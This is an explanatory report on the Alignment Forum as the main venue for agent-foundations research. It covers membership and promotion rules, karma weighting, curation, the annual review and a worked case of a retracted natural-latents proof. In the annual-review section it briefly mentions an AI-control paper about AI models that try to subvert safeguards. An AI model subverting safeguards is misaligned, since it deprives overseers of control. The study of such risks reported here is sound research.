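# The Alignment Forum as the main publication venue for agency theory

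## What is the Alignment Forum, and why did agency theorists publish there?

The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers publish and discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. The team behind LessWrong, a larger and more open discussion site, launched it in October 2018 and still runs it. Anyone can read the forum, but only a small membership can post to it freely. It has become the main publication venue for agency theory, also called agent foundations, which is the mathematical and conceptual study of what an agent is and how it reasons, decides and stays stable, whatever it is made of. Most results in the field since 2018 have appeared as forum posts. Few have gone through peer review, in which experts assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it.

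One of the field's older questions is whether an agent can trust an improved version of itself. Suppose that an agent reasons in a formal system T and acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers rewriting itself into a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The agent cannot foresee which proofs the successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe is in fact safe. But by Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, whenever T proves a statement of the form "if T proves A, then A", T also proves A. An agent that could prove the guarantee in T could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker system than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Another solution, as Patrick LaVictoire noted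 in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), lets an agent put off an action forever because each version is satisfied that a later one will act.

LaVictoire wrote that post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the small Californian non-profit that first set out agency theory as a research programme. The other problems on MIRI's list are similar. How should an agent make a decision when its surroundings contain predictions of that decision? What probability should it give to a mathematical statement it has neither proved nor refuted? How can it model itself as part of a world in which its actions may damage its hardware?

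For some years most of the people working on these questions were at MIRI or close to it, but that group has since dispersed. In the comments on a MIRI newsletter (2024), one participant complained that researchers who had left still had no institutional home. Another reported that AFFINE, a network set up for several of them, had raised only a little money. Others were never on MIRI's staff. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes work that one researcher began independently at the start of 2022, on a scale roughly equal to starting a doctorate. The organiser of the Dovetail fellowship used LessWrong's *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* to get new fellows started on posting there. Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow since November 2025, introduced a project about which agents must contain a model of their world. People in these positions often have no department or seminar, and a forum provides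 some of what those would.

### From an email group to the Alignment Forum

Before they had a forum of their own, many of these researchers talked in a closed email group on decision theory or wrote on LessWrong, which was then a group blog. MIRI wanted a place for mathematical collaboration that newcomers could find and join. It opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Paul Christiano's "Stable self-improvement as a research problem", a post about self-trust, was already there.

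LessWrong had been an awkward place to send mathematicians. According to *New forum for MIRI research*, academics who went there for the decision theory wondered why the site also discussed polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. The new forum had a narrow scope, and its first welcome text excluded anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise. A commenter objected that this might discourage the informal work that comes before a good definition, and might encourage "cargo cult formalization", or mathematics for show. The organisers changed the text to exclude "non-technical philosophizing" instead, which leaves more room for half-formed ideas.

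LessWrong's team announced a trial version of the replacement three years later, on 10 July 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, the team explained that the old site was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to enter. Agency theory had also become one of several approaches to alignment, and the team wanted people with different approaches to talk to each other. It chose a "semi-private" design in which only members could comment on the Alignment Forum, but anyone could read the same posts and reply on LessWrong.

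In the thread under that announcement, a contributor used to the old forum reported several faults in how the site handled LaTeX, the standard typesetting language of mathematics. The contributor explained that parts of the essays would eventually go into papers, and that copying each formula out by hand would be slow. So at least one user in 2018 saw a post as an early stage of a paper. Others were just learning to write up their ideas. Participants in MIRI's summer programme spent a day turning their ideas into posts and published so many at once that readers asked them to space the posts out. The same exercise had produced about two posts the year before.

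The full launch followed on 29 October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, explained that the team was importing everything from the old forum and redirecting its web addresses. The new site opened with three introductory sequences, which are series of posts meant to be read in order. The first to appear was *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, which sets out the main problems of agency theory. Agency theorists therefore had their archive and their colleagues on the site from the first day, and would have had to leave them to publish elsewhere.

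At the launch, the Alignment Forum's founders said that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that an online forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. In *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the forum's user guide, the team argued that a forum offers immediate publication, work that anyone can share with a link, and "distributed rating of quality (i.e. 'peer review')". The team called alignment research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet agreed on their basic questions and methods, and thought a forum was the most promising way to develop good standards.

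As that parenthesis about peer review shows, the founders were mainly betting that many readers rating a text after it appears could replace a few referees reading it closely beforehand. Their argument about speed is hard to dispute, but their argument about quality depends on whether the readers who vote have read the text nearly as closely as a referee would, and the FAQ offers no evidence on that.

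There was at least a demand for theory. During the trial, the team asked early users how often they would like to see each of eight kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical work like that done at MIRI, or at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, averaged 4.4, the highest score. Machine-learning research like that done by the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind came next at 4.2. Formal work whose bearing on alignment was unclear still scored 3.5. Only 34 people answered, all of them early users whom the team had invited, so the survey doesn't represent alignment researchers at large, but it does describe the forum's first audience, which was the relevant one for an agency theorist choosing where to post.

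### How a post reaches the forum

The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a database and user accounts. Every Alignment Forum post is also a LessWrong post, so the rules determine which LessWrong posts also appear on the Alignment Forum.

Members post and comment directly, without review, and the software copies whatever they write to LessWrong. The forum has about 50 to 100 members, according to its FAQ. They belong to alignment organisations or work with them, though working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. The administrators usually admit someone only after several members are excited about that person's work.

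Non-members can write on LessWrong, and any Alignment Forum member or administrator can promote their posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. The author keeps full ownership of the promoted text and can reply to comments on it there. Promotion also gives the author a vote on the Alignment Forum, where they begin to collect karma, a score based on readers' weighted votes. The two sites count karma separately.

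Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work directly to the Alignment Forum. Submissions enter a review queue, and the administrators decide within three days whether to accept them. If they reject a post, they give the author an explanation of at least one sentence. The post appears on LessWrong immediately, regardless of the decision, and people can discuss it there while the author continues editing. If several Alignment Forum members join that discussion, the administrators take it as a sign that the post belongs on the forum.

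Nobody is required to check a proof at any stage. The administrators judge whether a post is "a good fit", and the FAQ's generous rule of thumb is that a thought is welcome if its author would raise it with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop. Three days would be too short to read a long mathematical argument carefully anyway, and a member's post appears without even that much scrutiny. A theorem is tested only if a reader chooses to do so after publication.

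These rules have hardly changed in five years. In August 2026, the notice shown to non-members when they submit, *This is how submissions work for non-members of the AI Alignment Forum*, still gave the three-day decision and the one-sentence explanation. In September 2026, the forum's copy of the FAQ, under the heading *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, still listed the membership as 50 to 100. The team had used the same figure at the launch in 2018, so it is better read as a rough estimate than as a count. Readers also pointed out that the page's list of introductory reading was outdated, and a member of the team agreed but had not yet updated it. An administrator once raised the possibility of renaming the forum, or closing it and leaving others to fill the gap, but neither had happened by the autumn of 2026.

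LessWrong no longer publishes everything submitted to it. *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023) explains that a moderator reads a new user's first post or comment before it goes live and may reject it for reasons such as muddled reasoning or ignoring earlier discussion of the topic. Rejected texts appear on a public page, usually with the reason. In early 2026, in *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*, the team extended an automatic filter to established users. The site now rejects any post that scores above a set threshold for machine-written text, which authors may include only in labelled blocks. Since both sites use the same accounts and database, the promise of immediate publication presumably now holds only for authors whom LessWrong has already approved and whose prose passes the filter. The FAQ and the notice to non-members still state the promise without those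 conditions.

### Members as curators

The membership rules have drawn more public criticism than any other part of the forum's procedures. *How does one get invited to the alignment forum?*, a mild example, accepts that moderators should use their judgement and asks only for more detail about the work they hope to see, so that people know what to aim for.

A doctoral student in machine learning made a fuller complaint in 2021. The student had been trying to join the forum for more than six months, since the previous year, and had applied three times without hearing back. The student and a co-author, who was a member, had written a long review of research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The co-author posted it on the forum that April. The student was listed as an author but could not reply to comments there. Through the co-author, the student reached the moderators,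 who advised posting on LessWrong instead and then acknowledged that nobody was in charge of admitting members. The student worried most about how this would look to academics, since anyone may submit a paper to a conference.

An administrator replied that a software fault had kept co-authors from commenting. The administrator also conceded that the application form was misleading, since the team did not answer applications but treated them as information for its occasional rounds of invitations. But the administrator maintained that a member is more like a curator than an author. Each member can put anybody's post on the forum, so the team has to trust its members' judgement, and most people with posts on the forum are not members. The administrator compared members to a journal's editors or a conference's programme committee, which are no easier to join. The administrator added that nearly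 all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they would not take part in an open forum.

The comparison with editors is good but limited. A non-member could get work onto the forum by writing on LessWrong and, if necessary, asking an administrator to look at it, which is less trouble than submitting to a journal. But this only helped people who knew about it. One experienced user said in the same discussion that writing on LessWrong had never looked like a form of submission, because nobody seemed to be making a considered decision about what to promote. The group that acted as editors was also much smaller than the membership. One member reported having promoted the occasional comment but never another person's post, and the administrator confirmed that a few members did almost all of the promoting.

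The administrator acknowledged that the team might have a blind spot for interpretability, partly because that work was easier to publish in existing computer science journals than agency theory was, and so tended to happen where the team didn't see it. By contrast, the people who decided what belonged on the forum already knew the problems agency theorists worked on and saw the forum as a natural place to publish that work.

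One of the system's designers agreed in the thread that it was not working. The designers had kept the standard for membership very high, which made it opaque, and had hoped to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. The student had suggested that even a one-sentence reason for a refusal would be better than none. The administrator had warned that commenting on every submission would take two or three people working full time, but had outlined a queue with a decision in three business days. Both ideas went into the rules within months, in August 2021, but the standard for membership did not change.

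### The jobs of peer review

If a member resembles an editor, one can ask which editing and refereeing tasks the forum covers. Peer review of a mathematical paper assesses several things, including whether the proofs are correct and whether the results are interesting, and a journal combines these assessments into one decision to accept or reject. A paper may do well on one and badly on another, as when a theorem is correct but of no interest, or important but with a gap in its proof.

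A referee's first job is to check that the result is correct by following the argument, looking for steps that do not hold, and asking the author to fill the gaps. Few referees verify every line, but an editor has asked a named person with the right background to try, and that person has to report back. This matters more in mathematics than in most subjects, because later authors build on a theorem without proving it again, so an error in it can make their results wrong too.

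Referees also judge importance. They tell the editor whether a result is new and whether it answers a question people have, and readers with little time rely on that judgment. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, the managing editors of a new journal for alignment research, put this task first when they announced the journal in *An Alignment Journal* (2026). They described peer review as a public good that uses scarce expert time to sort new ideas for the community's attention. They said it is in short supply because individual reviewers gain little from doing it.

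People disagree about how much peer review improves a paper. *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, rests partly on the claim that authors who publish only there or as preprints find it hard to get deep feedback. A commenter with several physics publications was surprised by the implication that journals give better feedback, because the only useful remark referees had ever made on those papers was about a typo. This is one person's experience, and some mathematicians have had better ones, but it is a reason not to compare the forum with an ideal journal.

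For people who cannot follow the proof, a journal's most important job is certification. If a known journal accepts a paper, a hiring committee, a funder or a mathematician from another field can infer that a competent stranger approved of it. The alignment journal's organisers made certification one of their aims in a follow-up post of April 2026, also titled *An Alignment Journal*. They granted that online forums are extremely fast and that a few posts attract deep scrutiny. But they found the feedback uneven and hard for outsiders to interpret, and said that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. They added that universities regard such review as informal, so experts get little credit for the time they spend on it.

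Last, a journal fixes a permanent version that others can cite. It gives the paper a DOI, a lasting identifier that leads to the official copy, and normally publishes any later correction as a separate notice, so readers can tell what the author originally claimed. The forum's founders had a similar aim and hoped it would serve as the "archive and library" of alignment research. A forum post has a stable address, but its author can go on editing the text after other people have built on it.

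## What do karma, curation and the annual review measure?

The Alignment Forum doesn't require anyone to check a theorem before it is posted, so readers need other ways to decide which posts deserve their time and trust. They can look at a post's karma, whether the site's team has curated it, and how it did in LessWrong's annual review, which takes place a year or more after publication. Readers can learn a good deal from these signals about what other readers find interesting or important, but much less about whether a proof is correct, because a voter or moderator can give any of them without having followed the argument.

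### How votes add up

The value of a vote depends on who casts it. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a normal vote moves a score by one point, or by two once the voter has 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, which is worth 1 point from a new account, 6 at 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000, 13 at 100,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. A user's karma is the sum of the scores on everything they have written, so people whose past writing was popular have more say over what becomes popular. According to LessWrong's FAQ, this gives trusted users more influence than new ones. One user recalled that the team wanted to stop large numbers of newcomers from overwhelming the site's culture.

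Suppose that someone with 5,000 karma posts a new theorem. By default, the software casts the author's own strong vote, which adds 8 points. Twenty readers with less than 1,000 karma give it normal upvotes worth 1 point each, and ten readers with more than 1,000 give it normal upvotes worth 2 points each. Two prominent users with 25,000 karma each cast strong upvotes worth 10 points each. The post now has 68 points from 33 votes, and almost 30% of the score comes from two people. Then a mathematician who has never used the site finds a false step, opens an account and casts a strong downvote, which lowers the score to 67. A strong downvote from a user with 100,000 karma would have lowered it to 55.

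The mathematician could do much more by leaving a comment, which is the proper place for a counterexample, but a reader who sees only the score would hardly notice the objection. Vote weights also don't depend on subject. Someone who earned their karma with essays on nutrition or dating has as much influence over the LessWrong score of a theorem as someone who earned the same karma by proving theorems.

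The site's FAQ encourages people to upvote when they want to see more of something and downvote when they want to see less, rather than asking them to judge correctness. A voter can therefore reasonably upvote a serious attempt at a hard problem without reading the proof. Some users instead vote to move a post towards the total they think it deserves, so they may leave a good post alone if its score already looks high enough. As a result, a score of 100 mixes several kinds of opinion that a reader can't separate.

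Karma affects which posts people see. The homepage sorts recent posts by a formula, also used by the technology site Hacker News, that balances karma against age. A post with more upvotes stays near the top for longer, so more people read it, and some of them upvote it too.

A user commenting on the FAQ pointed out that most readers look only at the highest-scoring comments, so early ones keep collecting votes while good late ones go unnoticed. The user suggested dividing a comment's votes by the number of page views since it appeared. One team member promised to raise the matter with colleagues, and another thought the team had already changed the default comment order. The problem matters particularly for mathematics because finding an error in a long proof may take weeks, and by then most of the post's readers have gone.

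### The second score

A post that appears on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum has a score for each site. LessWrong shows both scores and marks the Alignment Forum's with an omega, while the Alignment Forum shows only its own. When someone who can vote on the Alignment Forum upvotes one of its posts on LessWrong, both scores rise. Everyone else's votes affect only the LessWrong score.

Members can affect Alignment Forum karma with their votes, and so can non-members whose work has been promoted to the forum. In the thread under the AI Alignment Forum launch announcement, a developer explained that the weight of these non-members' votes depends on the karma they have earned on the forum. In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum?*, a moderator listed the ability to give Alignment Forum karma among the things that come with membership.

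This makes the second score a better guide to specialist opinion than the first, since nobody earns voting weight on the forum by writing essays on nutrition. But the forum covers every approach to alignment, so a researcher who earned karma there for experiments on language models can vote with full weight on a theorem in decision theory. Neither score shows how many voters had the background to follow the proof, or how many of those tried to follow it.

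### Who curates, and what they look for

LessWrong's moderators curate about three posts a week, choosing ones that strike them as "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important", in the words of the FAQ. They choose from the site's frontpage posts, which should be relevant to its main interests, not depend on recent news, and try to explain rather than persuade. A curated post gets a star beside its title and a place in the homepage's curated section. The site's team also emails it to a mailing list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half of them open the message.

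Few papers on the theory of agents would reach so many people through a journal. However, the moderators' criteria don't mention checking proofs, and neither does the list of their routine duties, which covers sorting new posts, vetting new users, deleting spam and keeping discussions civil. A careful moderator might wait for specialists to comment before featuring a theorem, but no rule requires it. The only help with mathematics that the FAQ mentions is that moderators sometimes edit a post to fix its LaTeX.

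Curation could still make a post more reliable indirectly, because some of the extra readers it brings may be able to find a mistake. How often that happens depends on how many of the mailing list's subscribers know the relevant mathematics, and the selection criteria suggest that the list is meant for a general audience.

### The annual review, phase by phase

Karma records reactions from the days after publication, when people are excited about a post. LessWrong created the annual review to find out which posts still seem valuable later. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the December 2025 announcement of the review of posts from 2024, argues that a serious field needs a way to check whether the ideas it was excited about still make sense.

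The review begins with preliminary voting on any post from the year in question. One positive vote puts a post on a list where others can vote on it, and two move it to the discussion phase. For the next month, users write reviews, which are special comments that evaluate a post. The team asks reviewers for information that would help voters, such as how the post changed someone's plans or which misunderstandings it caused. A post needs at least one review to enter the final vote.

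Voters can support a post with a strength of 1, 4 or 9, which uses 1, 10 or 45 points respectively. (These figures fit the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, where *n* is the strength.) Votes can also be negative. Each voter has 500 points, and the software scales down the votes of anyone who uses more. Stronger votes use more points per unit of strength, so a voter can give 9s to eleven posts, for a combined strength of 99, or 4s to fifty posts, for a combined strength of 200.

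The software then weights these votes by karma as well. Until the review of 2022 posts, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as other users' votes. The team found this cut-off arbitrary and, as *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* explains, now multiplies each review vote by the strength of that user's strong vote. Most long-standing users get a multiplier of 8 or 9, and a few get as much as 14. A 9 counts as 81 if it comes from a user with 10,000 karma and as 9 if it comes from a new account.

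Ten specialists who think a theorem is outstanding and each give it a 9 contribute 90 before weighting. A hundred casual readers who mildly like it and each give it a 1 contribute 100. If the specialists have 10,000 karma each and the casual readers have 100 each, the multipliers raise these contributions to 810 and 300. If the specialists are university mathematicians with new accounts, their contribution stays at 90. The review therefore gives extra weight to the judgement of voters with high standing on LessWrong.

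One user objected that the budget was too large. Few people read enough posts to spend 500 points, they argued, so the most active users gain influence and others have to inflate their votes to keep up. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* gives the complaint some support. Users with at least 1,000 karma made up 121 of the 333 voters (36%) but cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes (56%). Their votes counted triple at the time, which would have given them about 79% of the total influence if their votes were as strong on average, before weighting, as everyone else's.

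Participation has grown since the first review, of posts from 2018, which had only 59 voters. The three latest completed reviews, including the one reported in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* in February 2026, were similar in scale:

| Posts from | Written | Nominated | Reviewed | Voters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 168 | 333 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 363 |

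For 2023 and 2024, the "reviewed" column counts only posts that also had a positive vote total. About 4% of the posts written in 2024 qualified.

The team displays the top 50 posts with artwork on a page called *Best of LessWrong* and features them on the homepage. In the early years it also published the winners as sets of printed books. If a critical review of a winning post earns at least 10 karma, the site displays the review whenever it features the post. The top post from 2023 was a paper on AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to subvert the safeguards. The winners' page shows a counterargument by John Wentworth, an independent researcher in agency theory, beside it. A reviewer who found a gap in a winning post's proof could attach a warning in the same way.

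### Does the review look for errors?

Some users doubt that the review is good at finding mistakes. In the comments on the 2025 announcement, one complained that the review includes no attempt to falsify anything, and proposed an "anti-review" to identify posts that were widely loved but turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. Someone replied that the existing process already does this well enough, since anyone can compare the highest-karma posts with the review's results to see which have fallen out of favour.

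That comparison would show a loss of enthusiasm, which may have nothing to do with error. Readers can lose interest in a correct theorem because nobody found a use for it, or go on trusting a false one that nobody has checked.

Another user noticed that the rules discourage critical reviews. A post becomes eligible for the final vote once it has one review, even a hostile one, so someone who thinks a post is undeserving does better to say nothing or wait until someone who likes it has reviewed it. The user suggested that critical reviews should not count towards eligibility. A member of the team added that any review also returns the post to the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it.

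A reviewer who explains the error in a false proof may help the post stay in the annual review, at least in the short run. If no one reviews the post, it drops out without any public finding that the proof was wrong.

The announcement ranks fields of inquiry by how well they can correct their errors, and puts those with formal validation, such as mathematics, at the top. It describes LessWrong as playing "on hard mode" because most of its questions can't be formally validated. Proofs in agency theory are among the few posts on the site whose correctness someone could settle by checking each line, but they go through the same process as essays on social life and stories about AI.

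### How agency theory has ranked

Agency theory has done well in the annual review for such a specialised subject. In the *2019 Review*, 88 people voted on 116 posts, and users with at least 1,000 karma put two posts by Abram Demski of MIRI in their top fifteen. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine whose forecasts affect what happens, came third. *Selection vs Control*, which separates two meanings of "optimisation", came eleventh. Both posts are conceptual, so their rankings show little about how voters treat proofs.

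More mathematical work has also reached the upper ranks. When the team took stock of the preliminary votes on posts from 2021, *Finite Factored Sets*, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for reasoning about time and causation, was among the leading alignment posts. The results for 2023 included a range of work in agency theory:

| Rank | Post | Subject |
|---:|---|---|
| 14 | *Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques* | A critical survey of a theory about which concepts different minds will share |
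| 17 | *Natural Latents: The Math* | New theorems for that theory |
| 47 | *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* | A programme to build a theory of agents from the mathematics of learning |
| 57 | *FixDT* | Decisions by agents whose beliefs can make themselves true |
| 70 | *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* | Proofs of cooperation between programs that can reason about each other |
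| 79 | *Why Not Subagents?* | Whether an agent can remain a committee with conflicting preferences |
| 96 | *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* | Rules for proving theorems with diagrams of probabilistic dependence |
| 200 | *There are no coherence theorems* | A critique of a standard argument about rational agents |

Only the first three made the top 50. *Natural Latents: The Math*, ranked 17th, proves its main theorems with diagrams. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, ranked 96th, sets out the rules for manipulating those diagrams. A referee would want to check the rules first, because an error in them could invalidate the proofs. Voters were deciding which post mattered more to them, and most readers care more about a theorem than about the rules used to prove it.

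Posts also compete with others on very different subjects. *Natural Latents: The Math* finished ten places above a guide to interior decorating, and a post on gene editing came third. A high rank means that a post impressed LessWrong's general readership. That is an achievement for a page of information theory, but the editors of a mathematics journal would not recognise it as one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith won the review of 2024 posts and had six posts in the top 50. Agency theory was prominent among the reviewers that year. Of the 94 people who wrote reviews, the team singled out Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, for "holding down the fort". It praised Kosoy for having a coherent, opinionated worldview and for choosing different subjects from other reviewers. Those qualities in a critic help readers see why a result might matter.

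### What reviewers and commenters checked

The discussion under *Natural Latents: The Math* shows how differently people read a post when reviewing it and when trying to use it. A natural latent is a hidden variable that we can recover, at least approximately, from any one of the observed variables. Once we know it, the observed variables are independent of each other. The post's main example is the pressure and temperature of a gas. We can measure them in either of two distant regions, and once we know them, the details of one region add almost nothing to what we know about the other.

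One reviewer called the post a future classic, explaining that natural latents could help to translate between different models of the world, but noted that nobody yet knew which agents and environments would produce many of them. Another gave it a 4 instead of a 9 because the idea had been fun to think with but not yet very useful in everyday reasoning. These reviews help readers judge the post's importance, but neither reviewer mentioned trying to verify its theorems.

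Ordinary commenters on the same page came much closer to refereeing. One worried about an arrow in the first step of a diagrammatic proof, tried removing it, and found that the later steps no longer fit together. Another proposed a simpler logical version of the argument, and someone checked both versions with a calculator and reported that they were not equivalent. A third offered a counterexample to one of the post's conjectures. A co-author replied that the conjecture applies only where a natural latent exists, and none did in that example.

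The most instructive exchange concerned a claim that the post makes in passing. It asserts that if no combination of values has probability zero, an exact natural latent can exist only when the observed variables are all independent. A reader doubted this, tried to prove a version with three variables, X, Y and Z, and got stuck. An author supplied the argument:

1. Assume that X is independent of Y given Z, and also independent of Z given Y.
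2. The distribution of X given both Y and Z is then the same as its distribution given Y alone, and the same as its distribution given Z alone.
3. So P(X | Y = *y*) equals P(X | Z = *z*) for every pair of values *y* and *z* that can occur together.
4. If no combination has probability zero, every pair can occur together. P(X | Z = *z*) must then be the same for all values of *z*, which means that X is independent of Z. By the same reasoning, X is independent of Y.

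The remaining pair, Y and Z, follows from a similar argument. The reader thanked the author and identified the step they had missed. A referee's query often goes much the same way, though here anyone could read the answer. But the reader chose which claim to question, and nobody was responsible for checking the rest of the post.

Sometimes a post's arguments are discussed in detail only after the vote. *Thoughts on Human Models*, which Garrabrant co-wrote, argues for considering AI systems that don't model people. It did poorly in the 2019 review. A colleague of Garrabrant's considered it one of the five or so most important recent posts for AI safety researchers, but admitted to not reviewing it because the colleague was not an alignment researcher and it seemed improper to ask for votes without giving detailed reasons. Under the announcement of the results, another researcher went through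 the post's arguments one at a time, and Garrabrant conceded that it had probably failed to convey the real reason for its conclusion. An author would want to get this feedback before publication, or at least before the vote.

The annual review can produce closer reading than this. When the team announced the results for posts from 2019, it thanked two people for "epistemic spot check" reviews, in which a reviewer investigates some of a post's claims. The team noted that such reviews often take more effort, which is probably why they stood out.

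### The call for a proper alignment review

In January 2023 the LessWrong team tried to build something closer to peer review on top of the annual review. Its call for reviewers, *Review AI Alignment posts*, reports that many people in the field wanted more reviewing. The team hesitated to set up an official system because alignment researchers had few shared standards and nobody on the team had time to maintain it. Instead, it asked researchers to try reviewing alignment posts from 2021. Users had nominated 88 of these posts, and the team listed ten front-runners that people were likely to read, and perhaps build on, for years.

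Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind whom the call had named as a supporter of more review, was sceptical. Shah thought much alignment writing was confused or asserted things without arguing for them, but doubted that reviewers would do better than authors. Shah expected them to mostly repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth pursuing, when it would be more useful to discuss its details.

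One commenter replied that a reviewer need not be more competent than an author, as long as the two make different mistakes. Shah agreed but still didn't expect reviewers to catch problems. Another commenter suggested dividing each review into two parts, one on the work's importance and one on its details, and said that discussion on the two forums covered importance well but rarely covered details. In Shah's experience, academic reviewers usually confirm quickly that a paper is new and addresses a recognised problem, and spend most of their effort on the details. Shah predicted that reviews on the forum would fail on the details because its comments already did, and because typical commenters didn't know enough about machine learning to judge machine learning papers.

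That last reason doesn't apply directly to agency theory, where a reader mainly needs probability, logic or learning theory. The thread on natural latents also shows that comments on agency theory can be very detailed. But Shah was predicting what people would write when asked to assess a whole post, and the two reviews of *Natural Latents: The Math* fit that prediction well.

Shah also explained why good criticism often stays private. Shah regularly gave authors feedback on papers, but guessed that publishing it would take about ten times as much work. A public review has to make sense to people with very different backgrounds, and the reviewer feels obliged to meet a higher standard. A member of the site's team acknowledged that a post may have been read carefully in a private document before it appeared. Other readers can't tell whether experts have checked a theorem in this way.

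The same team member wondered whether the annual review comes at the wrong time for close reading. Detailed criticism may be most useful soon after publication, and judgements of importance a couple of years later. But the team member also wanted someone to have examined all the "fiddly pieces" of a post before the community declared it to be of lasting value. The rules of the 2024 review still didn't require this, since a post could enter the final vote with a single review of any kind.

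The team has also tried paying reviewers. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists prizes for 31 reviews of 2022 posts: seven of $200, six of $100 and eighteen of $50. These sums may encourage someone to write down an opinion they already hold, but they are little compensation for several days spent checking a long proof, although academic referees usually get no money. The more important difference from a journal is that reviewers on LessWrong choose their own subjects, so a difficult post may get no reviews.

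### A false proof with more karma than a valid one

The annual review is at least partly independent of karma. After the vote on posts from 2019, Habryka reported "little correlation" between the results and the posts' karma, as in the previous year, and took this as a sign that the review was worth the effort. The correlation may be low partly because the vote covers only nominated posts, and correlations tend to be weaker within a narrow group. A low correlation also doesn't show that either the vote or karma measures correctness.

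Two posts on natural latents allow a more direct comparison. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof of a conjecture that had held up its authors' research for months. The proof had an invalid step that they could not repair, and they later added a notice saying so at the top of the post. In August 2026 they published a valid proof in a new post. When last checked, the post with the invalid proof had 127 karma points and the one with the valid proof had 100.

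Several readers offered congratulations in the comments on the first announcement. One shared a summary for a friend but admitted to having read only the introductory recap. Another had tried and failed to find a way around part of the argument. None of them reported the invalid step. Their votes stayed in the total after the correction, because the software doesn't ask people to vote again when a post changes. Anyone who wanted to withdraw an upvote had to return to the page to do so.

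So a post with a false proof can earn a high score and keep it, even with a correction at the top of the page. This one pair of posts can't show that karma is unrelated to correctness, or that readers prefer false proofs. The 27-point difference is small, equal to three strong votes from users with 10,000 karma each, and the older post had an extra year to collect votes. It also announced a solution to an open problem, while the newer post contained a result that many readers had once believed. Some people may have upvoted the older post because they admired the frank correction, and others may have downvoted it for the mistake.

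Measuring how well karma predicts correctness would require many posts whose theorems experts had confirmed or refuted, and each post's karma before anyone announced the verdict. It would also require comparing posts of similar age and subject by similarly well-known writers, since a well-known writer can expect more votes for any proof, whether or not it is correct.

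## What happened when a published theorem proved false?

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work together on natural latents, announced their theorem in a post in August 2025. Two readers refuted a step of the proof that October, but the post kept its karma. The unusually full public record includes the readers' code and Wentworth and Lorell's running notes, so anyone can follow the mistake from its source to the attempts at repair.

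### Two kinds of natural latent

Let X and Y be two observed variables and Λ a candidate for their natural latent. Two quantities from information theory measure how well we can recover Λ from either variable and how independent X and Y are given Λ. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X) is our average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, once we know X. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Λ) is the average number of bits we learn about X from Y when we already know Λ. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Λ.

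A *stochastic* natural latent with error ε satisfies three conditions:

- Mediation: I(X; Y | Λ) ≤ ε, so X and Y are nearly independent given Λ.
- First redundancy: I(Y; Λ | X) ≤ ε, so once we know X, Y adds almost nothing to what we know about Λ.
- Second redundancy: I(X; Λ | Y) ≤ ε, which is the same condition with X and Y exchanged.

A *deterministic* natural latent satisfies the same mediation condition, but its redundancy conditions are H(Λ | X) ≤ ε and H(Λ | Y) ≤ ε. X and Y must each nearly determine Λ on their own. This is stricter because, once we know X, we can't learn more about Λ from Y than the uncertainty that remains.

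Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. X is the first batch of results, Y is the second, and Λ is the bias, written out to many binary digits. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Either batch gives a good estimate of the bias. Adding the other reduces the uncertainty by a factor of about √2, which is half a bit of information, however many digits we write down. But 1,000 tosses determine only the first few digits and leave the later ones close to random, so each extra digit adds about one bit to H(Λ | X). The bias is therefore a tolerable stochastic natural latent but a very poor deterministic one.

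Rounding the bias is the obvious remedy, but it raises the mediation error. Coins with the same rounded bias can still differ slightly, so each batch again gives some information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell's *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), which introduced the stricter definition, applies it to the bias of a die "to reasonable precision". Alfred Harwood, one of the two readers who later found the mistake, worked through a version with 32 coins, each labelled with a five-digit binary string for its bias, and suggested discarding the noisy final digits.

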